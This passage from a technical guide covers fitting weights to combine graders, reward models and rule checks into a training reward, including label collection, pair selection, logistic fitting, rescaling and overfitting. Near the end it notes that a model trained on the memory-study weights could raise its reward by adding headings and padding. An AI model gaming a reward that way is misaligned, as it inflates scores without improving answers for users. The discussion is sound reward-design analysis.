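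A developer can estimate Σ from unlabelled responses, and so can look for duplicate signals before paying for any human judgments. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has a language model write criteria in several roles, deletes only exact copies, on the grounds that a requirement that appears under several roles is probably important. That makes sense if nobody will fit the weights, because repetition then serves as a crude weight. If the weights will be fitted to human judgments, it is better to merge or average the copies and use the judgments to determine how much the quality counts.

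### Dropping or keeping weak signals

In theory, a distinct signal should be kept even if it is only slightly better than guessing. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves that adding a grader never makes the best possible prediction worse if every grader's accuracy is known and their errors are independent. The ideal weight for a grader with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 at 70%, −0.85 at 30% and zero at 50%, so only a grader that is right exactly half the time adds nothing.

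Li tested this on four benchmarks of response pairs with known answers, using panels of language-model graders and reward models. Li used half the pairs to estimate each judge's accuracy and fit a recalibration curve, tested on the other half, and repeated this over 100 random splits. The curve has three adjustable numbers and converts the panel's total into a probability. The loss in the table penalises confident wrong answers, and lower is better.

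| Benchmark | Judges | Labelled pairs | Loss with all judges | Loss with the best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 350 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 2,985 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 1,865 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 419 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel beat the best three, five and ten judges in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was the best ten on LLMBar, where two of the added judges were right only 41% and 45% of the time. The advantage was largest with few labels. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the best five needed more than 300. Li recommends filtering out judges that are reliably below chance or whose answers often can't be parsed (one gave a readable verdict on only 54% of pairs). Adding judges may also not help if the panel is already large and its judges are closely related.

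These losses are suspiciously small. On JudgeBench, recalibration raised the panel's accuracy from 74% to 99.9%, and a plain majority vote's from 70% to 100%. A three-parameter curve whose only input is the panel's total can't identify which of the panel's answers were wrong. Most likely, nearly all the correct answers had the same label, perhaps because the data always stored the better response first, and the curve learned to output that label every time. If so, the results before recalibration are a better guide. They favour pruning, since the best three judges on JudgeBench were right 80.3% of the time and the full panel 73.9%.

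Even those results leave the question open for a regression, because Li sets each judge's weight from its own accuracy and so treats related judges as if they were independent. A regression that fits all the weights together can discount the overlap between judges, if it has enough labels to detect it.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, show how much that condition matters. They used 33 judges, a mix of reward models and graders, to pick correct answers to maths, science and general-knowledge questions. Weights fitted with every label beat equal weights by up to 11.2 points, but fitting on 1% of the labels cut accuracy by an average of 20.1%. They therefore estimated each judge's accuracy mostly from how the judges agreed with one another on unlabelled answers. With this method, dropping judges that accepted or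 rejected nearly every answer raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Almost all of the gain came from one of the four benchmarks, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

With still fewer labels, stricter filtering may be necessary. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, combined small programs that check whether a room plan or poster matches a description, using about ten human-labelled examples. They warn that logistic regression on so few examples can produce inaccurate weights that vary greatly with the choice of examples. They got the method of Saad-Falcon and colleagues to work only after removing programs that did badly on those examples.

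Another option is to keep every signal but give less weight to those that look unreliable. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this using entropy, a measure of how evenly a rule's ratings spread over the possible scores. A language model used ten safety rules to rate the responses in about 70,000 human comparisons. The link between high entropy and low accuracy mentioned in the previous section was strong, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 in the two datasets. *ENCORE* sets each weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy, so a rule with one more unit of entropy gets about 61% as much weight.

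On the safety part of RewardBench, ENCORE scored 88.5%, against 85.5% for equal weights and 84.2% for random ones. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks. With a different underlying model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights scored 77.7%. Averaging only the five rules with the lowest entropy did worse than weighting all ten, which is some evidence for keeping weak signals.

The theoretical argument is weaker than the results. In a fit to comparisons, each weight moves according to how consistently its signal favours the preferred response. If the signal favours neither response on average, the updates cancel and the weight stays near zero. This reasoning is correct, but the theorem defines a "maximally entropic" rule as one that does not rate correct responses higher, so it assumes the link between entropy and uselessness instead of explaining it.

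For yes-or-no signals, the link between entropy and accuracy can be reversed. A signal that is "yes" for every preferred response and "no" for every rejected one separates them perfectly, yet it has the highest entropy a two-valued signal can have. The formula would give the largest weight to a signal that always reads "yes", because its entropy is zero, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues would discard it. Entropy may be a sensible starting point for graded safety ratings like those in the study, but a developer should check it against human judgments before using it for anything else.

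A reasonable policy is to first remove signals that are constant, unstable, unparseable or duplicated, since finding them takes no human labels. Whether to also remove weak signals depends on how many labels there are to estimate their weights.

### What to ask people

People can mark whether each proposition is true of a response, rate the response as a whole, or compare it with another response. The table shows how many answers each method needs for 15 propositions and four responses to one prompt.

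| Type of label | Answers needed | Shows which signals are inaccurate | Shows how much each signal should count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for each proposition | 60 | Yes | No |
| Rating of each response | 4 | No | Yes |
| Comparison of every pair | 6 | No | Yes |

Yes-or-no labels take the most work, but each question is narrow, and a careful reader can usually answer it without being an expert in the trade-offs. The labels are less reliable for vague qualities. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a manual check of 600 such labels made by GPT-4o, which found 90.9% agreement, with disagreements mostly about completeness, specificity and clarity. Agreement was higher on which of two responses was better (96.0% of 50 pairs), because an error on one criterion often doesn't change the winner. Some of the pairs were probably easy, because every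 question had one response written to meet all the criteria and another written to score low.

Ratings are the quickest to collect, and they show the size of a difference as well as its direction. But one person's 5 may be another's 3, and the same person may become stricter over an afternoon. It is safest to use the differences between ratings that one person gave to responses to the same prompt. Four ratings produce six differences, but only three are independent, so a developer who counts them as six judgments will overestimate the amount of data.

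Comparisons avoid the problem of scale, but each one requires reading two responses and yields only a winner. They are usually the best choice for a small gold set used to fit weights, and a separate batch of yes-or-no labels can then be used to check the graders.

### Choosing pairs that separate the signals

Some comparisons are not worth paying people to judge because they reveal little about the weights. If both responses score the same on a signal, the comparison gives no information about that signal's weight. If one response is better on every signal, almost any sensible weights predict that people will prefer it. The information about the ratio between two weights comes from pairs in which the two signals conflict, such as an accurate but curt response and a friendly one with a small error.

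Signals that measure different things can also act like duplicates if the same response always scores higher on both. When the longer response in every pair is also the more accurate one, the developer can't tell from the fit whether people wanted length or accuracy. The developer needs some pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate.

Computing signals takes little effort compared with human reading, so the developer can generate many candidate pairs and choose which ones people will judge. Eight responses to a prompt make 28 possible pairs. In the standard logistic model of comparisons, the information a pair gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins, and it grows with the square of the signal differences. If the signal differences are the same, a pair that people would split evenly on gives about five times as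 much information as one they would split 95% to 5%. A good selection therefore favours pairs that people would split almost evenly on and that differ greatly in several signals, and it varies which signals conflict.

Selecting pairs this way introduces a bias, because an apparent conflict is often a grader's mistake. Suppose accuracy and tone really conflict in 10% of pairs, and the accuracy grader scores the wrong response higher in 5% of all pairs. Apparent conflicts then make up 14% of pairs, with 9.5 points from real conflicts and 4.5 from grader errors. The accuracy grader is therefore wrong in about a third of the selected pairs, and the fit will give it too little weight.

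Selected pairs are also harder than ordinary ones, so accuracy on them understates how well the reward works in general. The held-out set should be a random sample of the pairs that training will produce, and including some random pairs in the fitting data helps too. If the developer records the probability of choosing each pair, weighting each comparison by one over that probability corrects for the selection but makes the estimates noisier.

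### Labellers, ties and disagreement

Because fitted weights reflect the labellers' preferences, doctors should compare medical answers if the aim is clinical safety, and patients should compare them if the aim is an explanation patients can follow. Asking labellers for their reasons also helps. Zhang and colleagues let the person who wanted the layout add notes such as "the piano is not in the corner", and a language model used these notes to write new checks.

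Labellers should be able to mark a tie. If they must choose when they have no preference, they may pick at random, and the regression will treat that pick as a preference. A tie between the curt, accurate response and the friendly, slightly wrong one is useful because it implies that the weighted differences between their signals roughly cancel. In a logistic fit, the developer can count a tie as half a win for each side. With the hinge loss from the previous section, the developer can count it once in each direction. The loss is then constant for reward gaps up to 1 and grows beyond that, which discourages large gaps without forcing the rewards to be equal.

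The order of the responses can also matter. Yang and colleagues showed their language model each pair of criteria in both orders and recorded a tie if the answers conflicted. In Li's JudgeBench data, language-model judges gave the same verdict only 40% to 85% of the time when the responses were swapped. With people, the simplest approach is to randomise which response comes first and repeat some pairs in the opposite order.

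We can also use those repeats to estimate the highest accuracy a reward can appear to have. Suppose a label matches the person's settled opinion with probability q, and mistakes are random. Two labels of the same pair then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If people repeat their own choice 80% of the time, q is about 0.89. A perfect reward would then match about 89% of the labels, and one that is right 90% of the time would match about 81%. A real gain of four points in accuracy would appear as about three. Taking the majority of three independent labels would raise the limit to about 96%, for three times the work. This calculation is a simplification, because people are less consistent on the close pairs that careful selection favours.

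When labellers are each consistent but disagree with one another, averaging their judgments can hide the disagreement. If half prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the best single weight on length is near zero, which satisfies neither group. The developer should look at each person's choices before averaging, and may need to fit separate weights or decide whom to follow.

An appendix to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* reports no benefit from counting dependable labels more heavily. Li weighted individual comparisons in six preference datasets by indicators of reliability, such as the labeller's English proficiency or agreement with others. Predictions barely changed in four datasets and got worse in two.

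### Splitting the labels

A held-out set is a fair test only if its examples are independent of those used for fitting, so all the responses to one prompt have to stay on the same side of the split. Ranking four responses produces six comparisons, three of which follow from the others, because someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Splitting these comparisons at random would put some in the test set whose answers the fitting data already imply. *Small Language Models as Judges* avoids this by splitting its 1,042 questions into 417 for training, 104 for development and 521 for testing, and keeping every response with its question. Near-duplicate prompts should also stay together.

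Someone who dislikes bullet points will show it in every comparison. If their labels are in both the fitting set and the test set, the weights can score well by matching that one taste. Keeping all of a person's labels in one set tests whether the weights work for people whose labels were not used to fit them. This matters less if the labellers are the only people the reward has to satisfy, such as a small policy team.

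Splitting the data by both prompt and person can waste a lot of it. If everyone labels every prompt and the developer holds out 20% of each, only 4% of the labels come from a held-out person on a held-out prompt, 64% are available for fitting, and the remaining 32% go unused. Giving each group of labellers its own prompts from the start avoids this loss.

Labels used to improve the signals also count as fitting data. Zhang and colleagues used their ten or so examples to write the checking programs, filter those programs and set their weights, so they could no longer use those examples to measure how well the result worked.

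## Fitting the weights

Once the labels are split, fitting the weights takes a few lines of code. The hinge loss that OpenAI used suits rankings that come from consistent rules. People are less consistent, so fits to human choices usually use logistic regression, which predicts how often people will choose a response instead of requiring the better one to win every time.

### The procedure

1. Calculate every signal for every response in the fitting set.
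2. Standardise each signal. Find its mean m and its standard deviation d (a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean) over those responses, and replace each value s with z = (s − m)/d.
3. For each comparison, subtract the standardised signals of response b from those of response a.
4. Fit a logistic regression with no intercept to these differences, with a penalty on large weights. The outcome is 1 if the person chose a and 0 if they chose b.
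5. Save m and d for every signal along with the weights.

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used essentially this method to combine a language model's scores for separate qualities. The means and standard deviations should come from the fitting data alone, so that the held-out examples don't influence the weights.

The regression assumes that the probability of a person choosing a over b is

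P = σ(w·(z_a − z_b)) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the gap between two scores affects the choice. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers train ordinary reward models with the same formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes that training as logistic regression on reward differences.

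Standardising the signals matters because the penalty applies equally to all weights. Without it, a signal with a narrow range would need a large weight and would be penalised more heavily just because of its scale. Standardising does not change what an unpenalised fit can predict, because a signal whose values are ten times as large gets a weight one-tenth the size.

Some data sets always store the chosen response first, so every outcome is 1, and many regression programs will not run on such data. The developer can swap the two responses in a random half of the pairs, which flips the sign of each difference and changes the outcome to 0 in those pairs. If the regression has no intercept, swapping does not change the fitted weights.

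### One step by hand

Suppose there are two signals, an accuracy score and a friendliness score, with current weights of 0.8 and 0.4. A person prefers a response that is 1.0 standard deviations more accurate than its rival and 0.5 less friendly. The gap in total reward is

0.8 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.6

and σ(0.6) = 0.646, so the current weights give this choice a probability of 64.6%. To raise that probability, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction of the signal differences, multiplied by the remaining error, 1 − 0.646 = 0.354. That direction, the gradient, is (0.354, −0.177). A step of size 0.5 gives

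- accuracy: 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.354 = 0.977
- friendliness: 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.177 = 0.311

The gap is now 0.821, and the probability is 0.695. The weight on accuracy rose and the weight on friendliness fell because the preferred response was more accurate but less friendly.

A full fit averages these steps over all the comparisons and repeats the process until the average is zero. The starting weights don't affect the result, because the loss has no false minimum where the algorithm could get stuck.

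Unlike the hinge loss, the logistic loss gives every pair some influence on the weights. When the preferred response leads by 3, the pair still moves the weights by about 5% of its signal differences. If some set of weights ranks every fitting pair correctly, doubling those weights always improves the fit, so the weights grow without limit unless a penalty stops them. Such weights often exist when the gold set is small. The next section covers how to choose the penalty's strength.

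### When to include an intercept

An intercept is a constant, b, added to the gap, so that the probability becomes σ(w·(z_a − z_b) + b). Most fits should leave it out, because two responses with identical signals should have an even chance of winning, and a non-zero intercept would prevent that.

An intercept is appropriate when a and b differ systematically in a way the signals don't measure. Suppose a is always the response on the left, and people with no preference tend to pick the left one. An intercept of 0.2 would mean they choose it 55% of the time. The developer can fit the intercept to keep this habit from distorting the weights, then discard the intercept because position should not affect the reward.

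The same problem arises when a always comes from one system and b from another. If system a writes longer responses and people dislike its responses for some unmeasured reason, a fit without an intercept would attribute part of that dislike to length. But here the intercept represents a real difference in quality that people care about, so discarding it loses information. It is better to find a signal that measures the difference.

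Subtracting the mean from the differences has the same effect as adding an intercept. A developer can avoid this by standardising the individual responses' signals, as in the procedure above, or by dividing the differences by their standard deviation without centring them.

Properties of the prompt, such as its topic, cancel out when the developer subtracts one response's signals from the other's. They can still change a signal's weight if the developer multiplies them by the difference in that signal between the two responses. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, using 1,130 pairs of plans for repairing damage done by an AI agent. People rated both plans in each pair on eight attributes, such as speed and communication, and chose the better one. The fitted weight on communication was 0.31 higher for scenarios about granting people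 access to computer systems and 0.12 lower for scenarios about social media engagement.

Two features of that study limit what a developer can learn from the weights. The attribute scores came from the people who made the choices rather than from automatic signals, so someone who liked a plan may have rated it highly on everything. The researchers also estimated these topic effects one attribute at a time, so an attribute's estimated effect can include the effect of another attribute that tends to accompany it.

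### Converting the weights back to raw units

To score new responses, the developer can standardise their signals with the saved means and standard deviations, or convert the weights once and use the raw signals. The raw weight is the standardised weight divided by the signal's standard deviation:

v = w/d

The means add the same constant to every response's total, so they can be left out without changing any ranking.

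Suppose the accuracy score runs from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and the friendliness score is a probability with a standard deviation of 0.25. Weights of 0.8 and 0.4 on the standardized scores become 0.8/2.0 = 0.4 and 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 on the raw scores. The raw differences in the comparison above were 2.0 and −0.125, so the gap is still 0.4 × 2.0 − 1.6 × 0.125 = 0.6.

The scaling constants must stay fixed after the fit. Suppose training makes nearly every response friendly, and the standard deviation of the friendliness score falls from 0.25 to 0.05. If the training code recalculates the standard deviation, the raw weight on friendliness rises from 1.6 to 8. A small difference in friendliness would then count five times as much as it did in the human judgments.

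Some training methods rescale the signals by design. *GDPO* (2026) describes one that standardises each reward separately across the responses to a single prompt before adding the rewards together. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses this method to train a model to turn music into programs, explains that without this step, rewards that vary a lot can dominate the sum whatever weights the developer intended.

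Standardising each signal within a group of responses helps when someone has chosen the weights by hand, but it can undo a fit. Suppose four responses have friendliness scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91. With the frozen standard deviation of 0.25, a difference of 0.01 is 0.04 standard deviations. The standard deviation within this group is only 0.005, so the same difference is 2 standard deviations and counts 50 times as much. A developer who plans to train this way should fit the weights to signals scaled in the same way, or keep the frozen constants and standardise only the total.

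### How much influence a signal has

A signal's influence on the total reward is its raw weight multiplied by its spread. The standardised weights already give this influence, using the spread over the whole fitting set. But training compares responses to the same prompt, and the spread among those can be much smaller. In this invented example, easy questions get high accuracy scores however the model answers them.

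| Signal | Raw weight | Spread over all responses | Influence over all responses | Spread within a prompt | Influence within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Friendliness | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

Accuracy appears to count twice as much as friendliness, but friendliness has more influence over which response to a given prompt scores higher. Reporting how much each one affects the ranking of responses to the same prompt avoids giving this false impression.

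*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positively correlated rewards raise each other's covariance with the total, so each moves with the total more than its own weight suggests. For standardised signals, a signal's covariance with the total is its own weight plus each other signal's weight times the correlation between the two. Two signals with weights of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 each have a covariance of 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 with the total, while an independent signal with a weight of 0.7 has a covariance of 0.7. Training could therefore raise the two correlated signals more, even though each has a smaller weight.

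### Keeping one reward model's weight at 1

Mu and colleagues added their rule signals to an existing reward model and fixed that model's weight at 1, which keeps the total on the reward model's scale. Fixing the weight also means that a strong penalty shrinks only the rule signals' contribution. If every weight were free, the penalty would shrink the reward model's contribution too.

Fixing the reward model's weight at 1 causes a problem in a logistic fit. Only the ratios between weights matter for ranking responses, as Shi and Knox (2026) also note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, but in a logistic fit the overall size of the weights reflects how predictable people's choices are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that score differences have random noise with a fixed scale of 1. With the weight also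 fixed at 1, a gap of 1.3 in the reward model's scores implies that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 79% of the time, other signals being equal. This may be badly wrong if the scores are on a different scale.

Suppose people's choices follow a weight of 0.25 on the reward model and 0.5 on a grader. If the developer fixes the reward model's weight at 1 and fits only the grader's, the grader's weight should be 2 to keep the same ratio. But if the reward model's score differences have a standard deviation of 2 and are unrelated to the grader's, the fit gives only about 0.8. Fixing the reward model's weight at 1 gives its score differences four times too much weight, which makes its predictions too confident, and changing the grader's weight can't correct that.

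The developer can fix this by fitting both weights freely and then dividing them by the reward model's weight, which gives 1 and 2. Equivalently, the developer can keep the reward model's weight at 1 and fit one extra number, here 4, that divides the whole gap. Neither method works well if the fitted weight on the reward model is close to zero, because dividing by a small, uncertain number makes all the other weights uncertain too. A weight near zero would also suggest that the reward model contributes little on these prompts.

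### Other ways to fit

| Method | When it suits |
|---|---|
| Least squares | Consistent raters have given numerical ratings |
| Partial least squares | There are many correlated signals and few labels |
| Sign constraints | The developer knows in advance which direction is better |
| Small non-linear model | There are enough labels to show that a straight line fits badly |

**Least squares** chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. It uses the size of each preference, so a difference of four points counts for more than a difference of one. Fitting to ratings of single responses requires an intercept, because those ratings have an average level that the signals don't explain.

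But a fit that predicts ratings more accurately can rank responses less accurately. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) used regression to correct a grader's ratings, starting from the grader's score and a numerical representation of its written explanation. With 859 human ratings of summaries, a penalised least-squares fit cut the squared error from 6.35 to 2.63, but the rank correlation with people's ratings (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) fell from 0.27 to 0.21. With 2,030 ratings of chat responses, the rank correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.19.

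A fit can reduce the squared error just by learning that people give higher ratings than the grader does, or that some prompts get higher ratings than others. Neither helps to choose between two responses to the same prompt. Before fitting a reward, the developer should subtract each prompt's average from both the ratings and the signals, and leave out the intercept.

**Partial least squares** copes better with many overlapping signals. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, used it to combine graders and existing text metrics with fewer than 100 human labels. In its simplest form, with X as the standardised signals and y as the human labels, it finds the weights w of length 1 that maximise

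cov(Xw, y)²

The solution gives each signal a weight proportional to its own covariance with the labels. If three standardised signals have correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with the labels, their weights are in the ratio 5:4:1. The method then fits one more number to set the scale. Because it doesn't try to separate the effects of near-duplicate signals, it can't give them weights such as 5 and −3, as ordinary regression can.

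The cost is that partial least squares counts duplicates twice, just as equal weights do, so merging them before the fit still helps.

Ryan and colleagues compared their system with a single grader on five tasks. When both used the model Qwen3-32B, the system's rankings were closer to people's on all five. The gain was largest for code completion, where the system's rank correlation with people's judgments was 0.145 and the single grader's was 0.025. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the system did worse than the single grader on travel plans (−0.03 against 0.20), though both figures were very uncertain. The system also writes and selects its own metrics, so these results don't show how much the fitting method contributed.

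**Sign constraints** prevent a signal from getting a weight with the wrong sign. The developer sets up every signal so that higher is better and requires all weights to be at least zero, as Shi and Knox also do in their method for choosing reward weights. In a logistic fit, the simplest way to enforce this is to reset any negative weight to zero after each step.

Ryan and colleagues instead delete graders with negative weights as a last step, after the fit. A constraint has the advantage of letting the other weights adjust during the fit. Neither approach is always right, because a negative weight can be useful. If a helpfulness grader scores long responses higher than people do, a negative weight on length can correct the bias. Constraints are therefore safest for signals that measure something clearly good or bad and overlap little with the others.

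**Small non-linear models** can fit a curve for each signal, or let one signal change the effect of another. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models on ten graders' scores for 2,000 responses. The models were fitted to ratings from language models playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. A small neural network explained 57.8% of the variation in these ratings, and a sum of ten fitted curves explained 57.5%, compared with 54.4% for a linear baseline and 49.8% for a plain average of the graders. The linear baseline therefore achieved more than half of the improvement over the plain average. The simulated ratings may not resemble real people's.

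When the judgments are comparisons, a non-linear model f has to score each response before one score is subtracted from the other, as in σ(f(s_a) − f(s_b)). A curve fitted to the differences between the responses' signals can predict choices but can't score a single response. Often a developer can keep the linear fit and add a new signal, such as a length score that stops rising after 500 words, or one like OpenAI's class signals, which are products of several probabilities.

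### A fit to people's own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a fit similar to the one described here, using people's choices about responses to their own questions. The researchers studied when people prefer responses that draw on memory, a chatbot's ability to use what it knows about a user from earlier conversations.

Participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile of themselves and a list of recent questions, and added events from the past month. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one response with access to nine retrieved memories and one without. A language model picked 15 pairs per person in which memory made a substantial difference. Participants then said which response they would rather receive, and whether it was slightly or much better.

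The number of usable judgments fell quickly:

| Judgments | Number left |
|---|---|
| All collected | 1,047 |
| After removing repeats, which tested consistency | 972 |
| After removing incomplete pairs and careless answers (87 people remained) | 821 |
| After removing ties | 673 |
| After removing slight preferences | 291 |

People did not generally prefer responses that used their memories. With ordinary instructions, they chose the response with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, and called the rest ties. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal details whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

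To find features, the researchers showed a language model small batches of labelled pairs, asked what explained the choices, and merged its answers. One run produced 12 features. They standardised these and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. To test the fit, they split the data five ways, keeping each participant's judgments on one side of each split. They repeated the feature search on the training side of each split, so people in the test set influenced neither the features nor the weights. They ran the five-way split with ten different shuffles and averaged the ten predictions for each pair.

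| Method | Accuracy on the 291 clear pairs |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the response without memory | 55.0% |
| Off-the-shelf reward model, shown the memories | 52.9% |
| Off-the-shelf reward model, not shown them | 58.8% |
| Grader asked which response the user would prefer | 58.1% |
| Grader given the same criteria | 59.6% |
| Fitted weights, memory features only | 62.5% |
| Fitted weights, other features only | 67.0% |
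| Fitted weights, all 12 features | 72.8% |

The fitted weights beat the grader that used the same criteria by 13 points, a large gain from so few labels. But the comparison also reflects a difference in how the two methods could treat length. The grader's instructions discouraged it from preferring a response merely for being longer, whereas the regression could learn that people liked long responses.

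Some of the accuracy may also come from differences between the three models that wrote the responses. People usually preferred the response with memory in Claude's pairs and the one without it in Gemini's. Choosing the more popular option for each model would get about 64% right, 8 or 9 points less than the fitted weights. The fitted weights lead by 14 points on GPT's 110 pairs, but by only three pairs on Claude's 45.

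Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later. They repeated their choice 68% of the time overall, and 73.9% of the time when their first preference had been strong. The researchers describe the fitted model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching that consistency, but a model could score higher than 73.9%. By the calculation in the previous section, people who agree with themselves 73.9% of the time choose in line with their settled opinion about 85% of the time, so a perfect reward would match about 85% of their choices. The 73.9% is also imprecise because it is based on 46 pairs.

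The researchers then fitted the model to all 291 pairs to see which features counted most. A positive weight favours the response with memory.

| Feature | Standardised weight |
|---|---|
| More headings | +0.646 |
| Greater length | +0.571 |
| Relevance of the memories to the question | +0.386 |
| Personal assumptions justified by the memories | +0.323 |
| Unwarranted personal assumptions | −0.201 |
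| Clear next action | +0.191 |
| Advice rather than facts, averaged over both responses | +0.147 |
| Commitment to one recommendation | +0.125 |
| Discussion of options, averaged over both responses | +0.124 |
| Breadth of coverage | −0.083 |
| Effort needed before acting on the answer | +0.036 |
| Suitable language and tone | +0.030 |

The two largest weights are on headings and length. A response one standard deviation ahead on both has 3.4 times the odds of winning, other features being equal. Longer responses tend to have more headings, so the split between these two weights is uncertain. Length may also stand in for useful content that no other feature measures.

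This fit rightly includes an intercept, because memory was always on the same side of the comparison. But the result can't serve directly as a total reward, because the intercept and three of the features have no meaning for a single response. One of these features is the relevance of the memories, which describes the prompt, and the other two are averages over both responses. The three features help predict whether memory will win on a given question, but they would be the same for both responses in the pair. Dropping them leaves nine features, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives no accuracy for that version.

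The researchers did not train a model on the combined reward, and they name doing so as an important next step. A model trained with these weights could raise its reward by adding headings and padding, without using memory any better. A developer could keep headings and length in the regression, so that other features don't get credit for them, and then reduce or remove the weights on headings and length before training. This would override part of what people chose, so the developer should first ask some of those people to compare responses that differ only in length or formatting.

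## Detecting and preventing overfitted weights

A weighted sum of 20 signals can overfit even though it has only 20 numbers to adjust. A gold set may hold only 50 or 100 comparisons, and at that size a regression can match many of the judgments by chance.

### How many random labels 20 weights can fit

Weights reproduce a judgment if they give the preferred response the higher total reward. With 20 signals and 20 comparisons, a developer can find weights that reproduce all 20 judgments by solving 20 linear equations in 20 unknowns. Each equation sets response a's total reward minus response b's to 1 if the person chose a and to −1 if they chose b. The equations have a solution whatever the person chose, even if they chose by coin toss, as long as no comparison's signal differences are a weighted sum of the others'.

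In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many sets of labels can be fitted perfectly when there are more comparisons than signals. With two signals, only the ratio and signs of the weights affect the ranking, so each ranking rule is a point on a circle. Each comparison cuts the circle in half. Weights on one side predict a, and weights on the other predict b. Three comparisons cut the circle into six arcs, and all the weights in one arc make the same three predictions. Six of the eight possible sets of labels can therefore be fitted perfectly. Four comparisons make eight arcs, so half of the 16 possible sets can be fitted.

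For n signals and N comparisons in general position, the number of sets of labels that some weights can fit is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n−1)]

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N−1. Dividing by 2^N gives the chance that random labels can be fitted perfectly. This is also the chance of getting fewer than n heads in N−1 coin tosses. For 20 signals and 40 comparisons, that means fewer than 20 heads in 39 tosses, which happens exactly half the time.

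| Comparisons | Chance that some weights fit random labels perfectly | Accuracy of a least-squares fit on the random labels it was fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 97% | 92% |
| 40 | 50% | 84% |
| 60 | 0.4% | 76% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 69% |
| 200 | practically 0 | 63% |
| 400 | practically 0 | 59% |

The last column, which is approximate, shows that overfitting continues long after there are too many comparisons to fit perfectly. With 100 comparisons, the fitted weights match about 69% of the labels even though the labels are pure noise, and they would match 50% of new ones. Real judgments combine a preference with some noise, and a regression fits both.

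Rankings make the problem worse because their comparisons are not all independent. Suppose a combined reward has 20 weights and people rank four responses to each of six prompts, which produces 36 comparisons. If the weights order the three neighbouring pairs in each ranking correctly, the other comparisons follow. The 20 weights therefore have to meet only 18 conditions, so some set of weights will reproduce all 36 comparisons whatever order people chose.

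### Weights that grow without limit

When the weights score the preferred response higher in every comparison, logistic regression has no finite best fit, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. For example, if the preferred response leads by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 in three comparisons, doubling the weights doubles each lead and lowers the loss.

| Weights multiplied by | Probability given to the closest choice | Average logistic loss |
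|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.045 |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the algorithm keeps enlarging the weights until it runs out of steps, and the result depends on when it stops. If it runs for long enough, the ratios between the weights settle at the values that make the smallest lead in any comparison as large as possible for weights of a given overall size. A few close comparisons determine those ratios, and people are most likely to have judged close comparisons inconsistently.

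The same thing can happen to a single weight in a large data set. Suppose a disallowed-content classifier differs between the two responses in only three of 500 comparisons, and people chose the cleaner response all three times. A larger penalty on that signal improves those three predictions and leaves the other 497 unchanged, so its weight grows without limit while the other 19 converge. Even if people chose at random, all three choices would favour the same side a quarter of the time.

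Oversized weights do the most harm when the developer has fixed a reward model's weight at 1, because the other signals then overwhelm it. With the hinge loss that OpenAI used, larger weights stop reducing the loss once the preferred response in every pair scores at least 1 higher than the other. But many different sets of weights may then have zero loss, and the labels can't be used to choose between them.

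### Equal weights as the baseline

Accuracy on the fitting data can't show whether the weights are good, so a developer needs to test them against a baseline on held-out comparisons. The natural baseline is the unweighted sum of the standardised signals, with each signal's sign set so that higher is better. It uses no labels, so it can't overfit them.

Counting only the comparisons on which the fitted-weight and equal-weight totals disagree helps. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 held-out comparisons, and the fitted weights are right on 12 of those and the equal weights on 8. The fitted weights lead by four percentage points, but a fair coin would give 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time.

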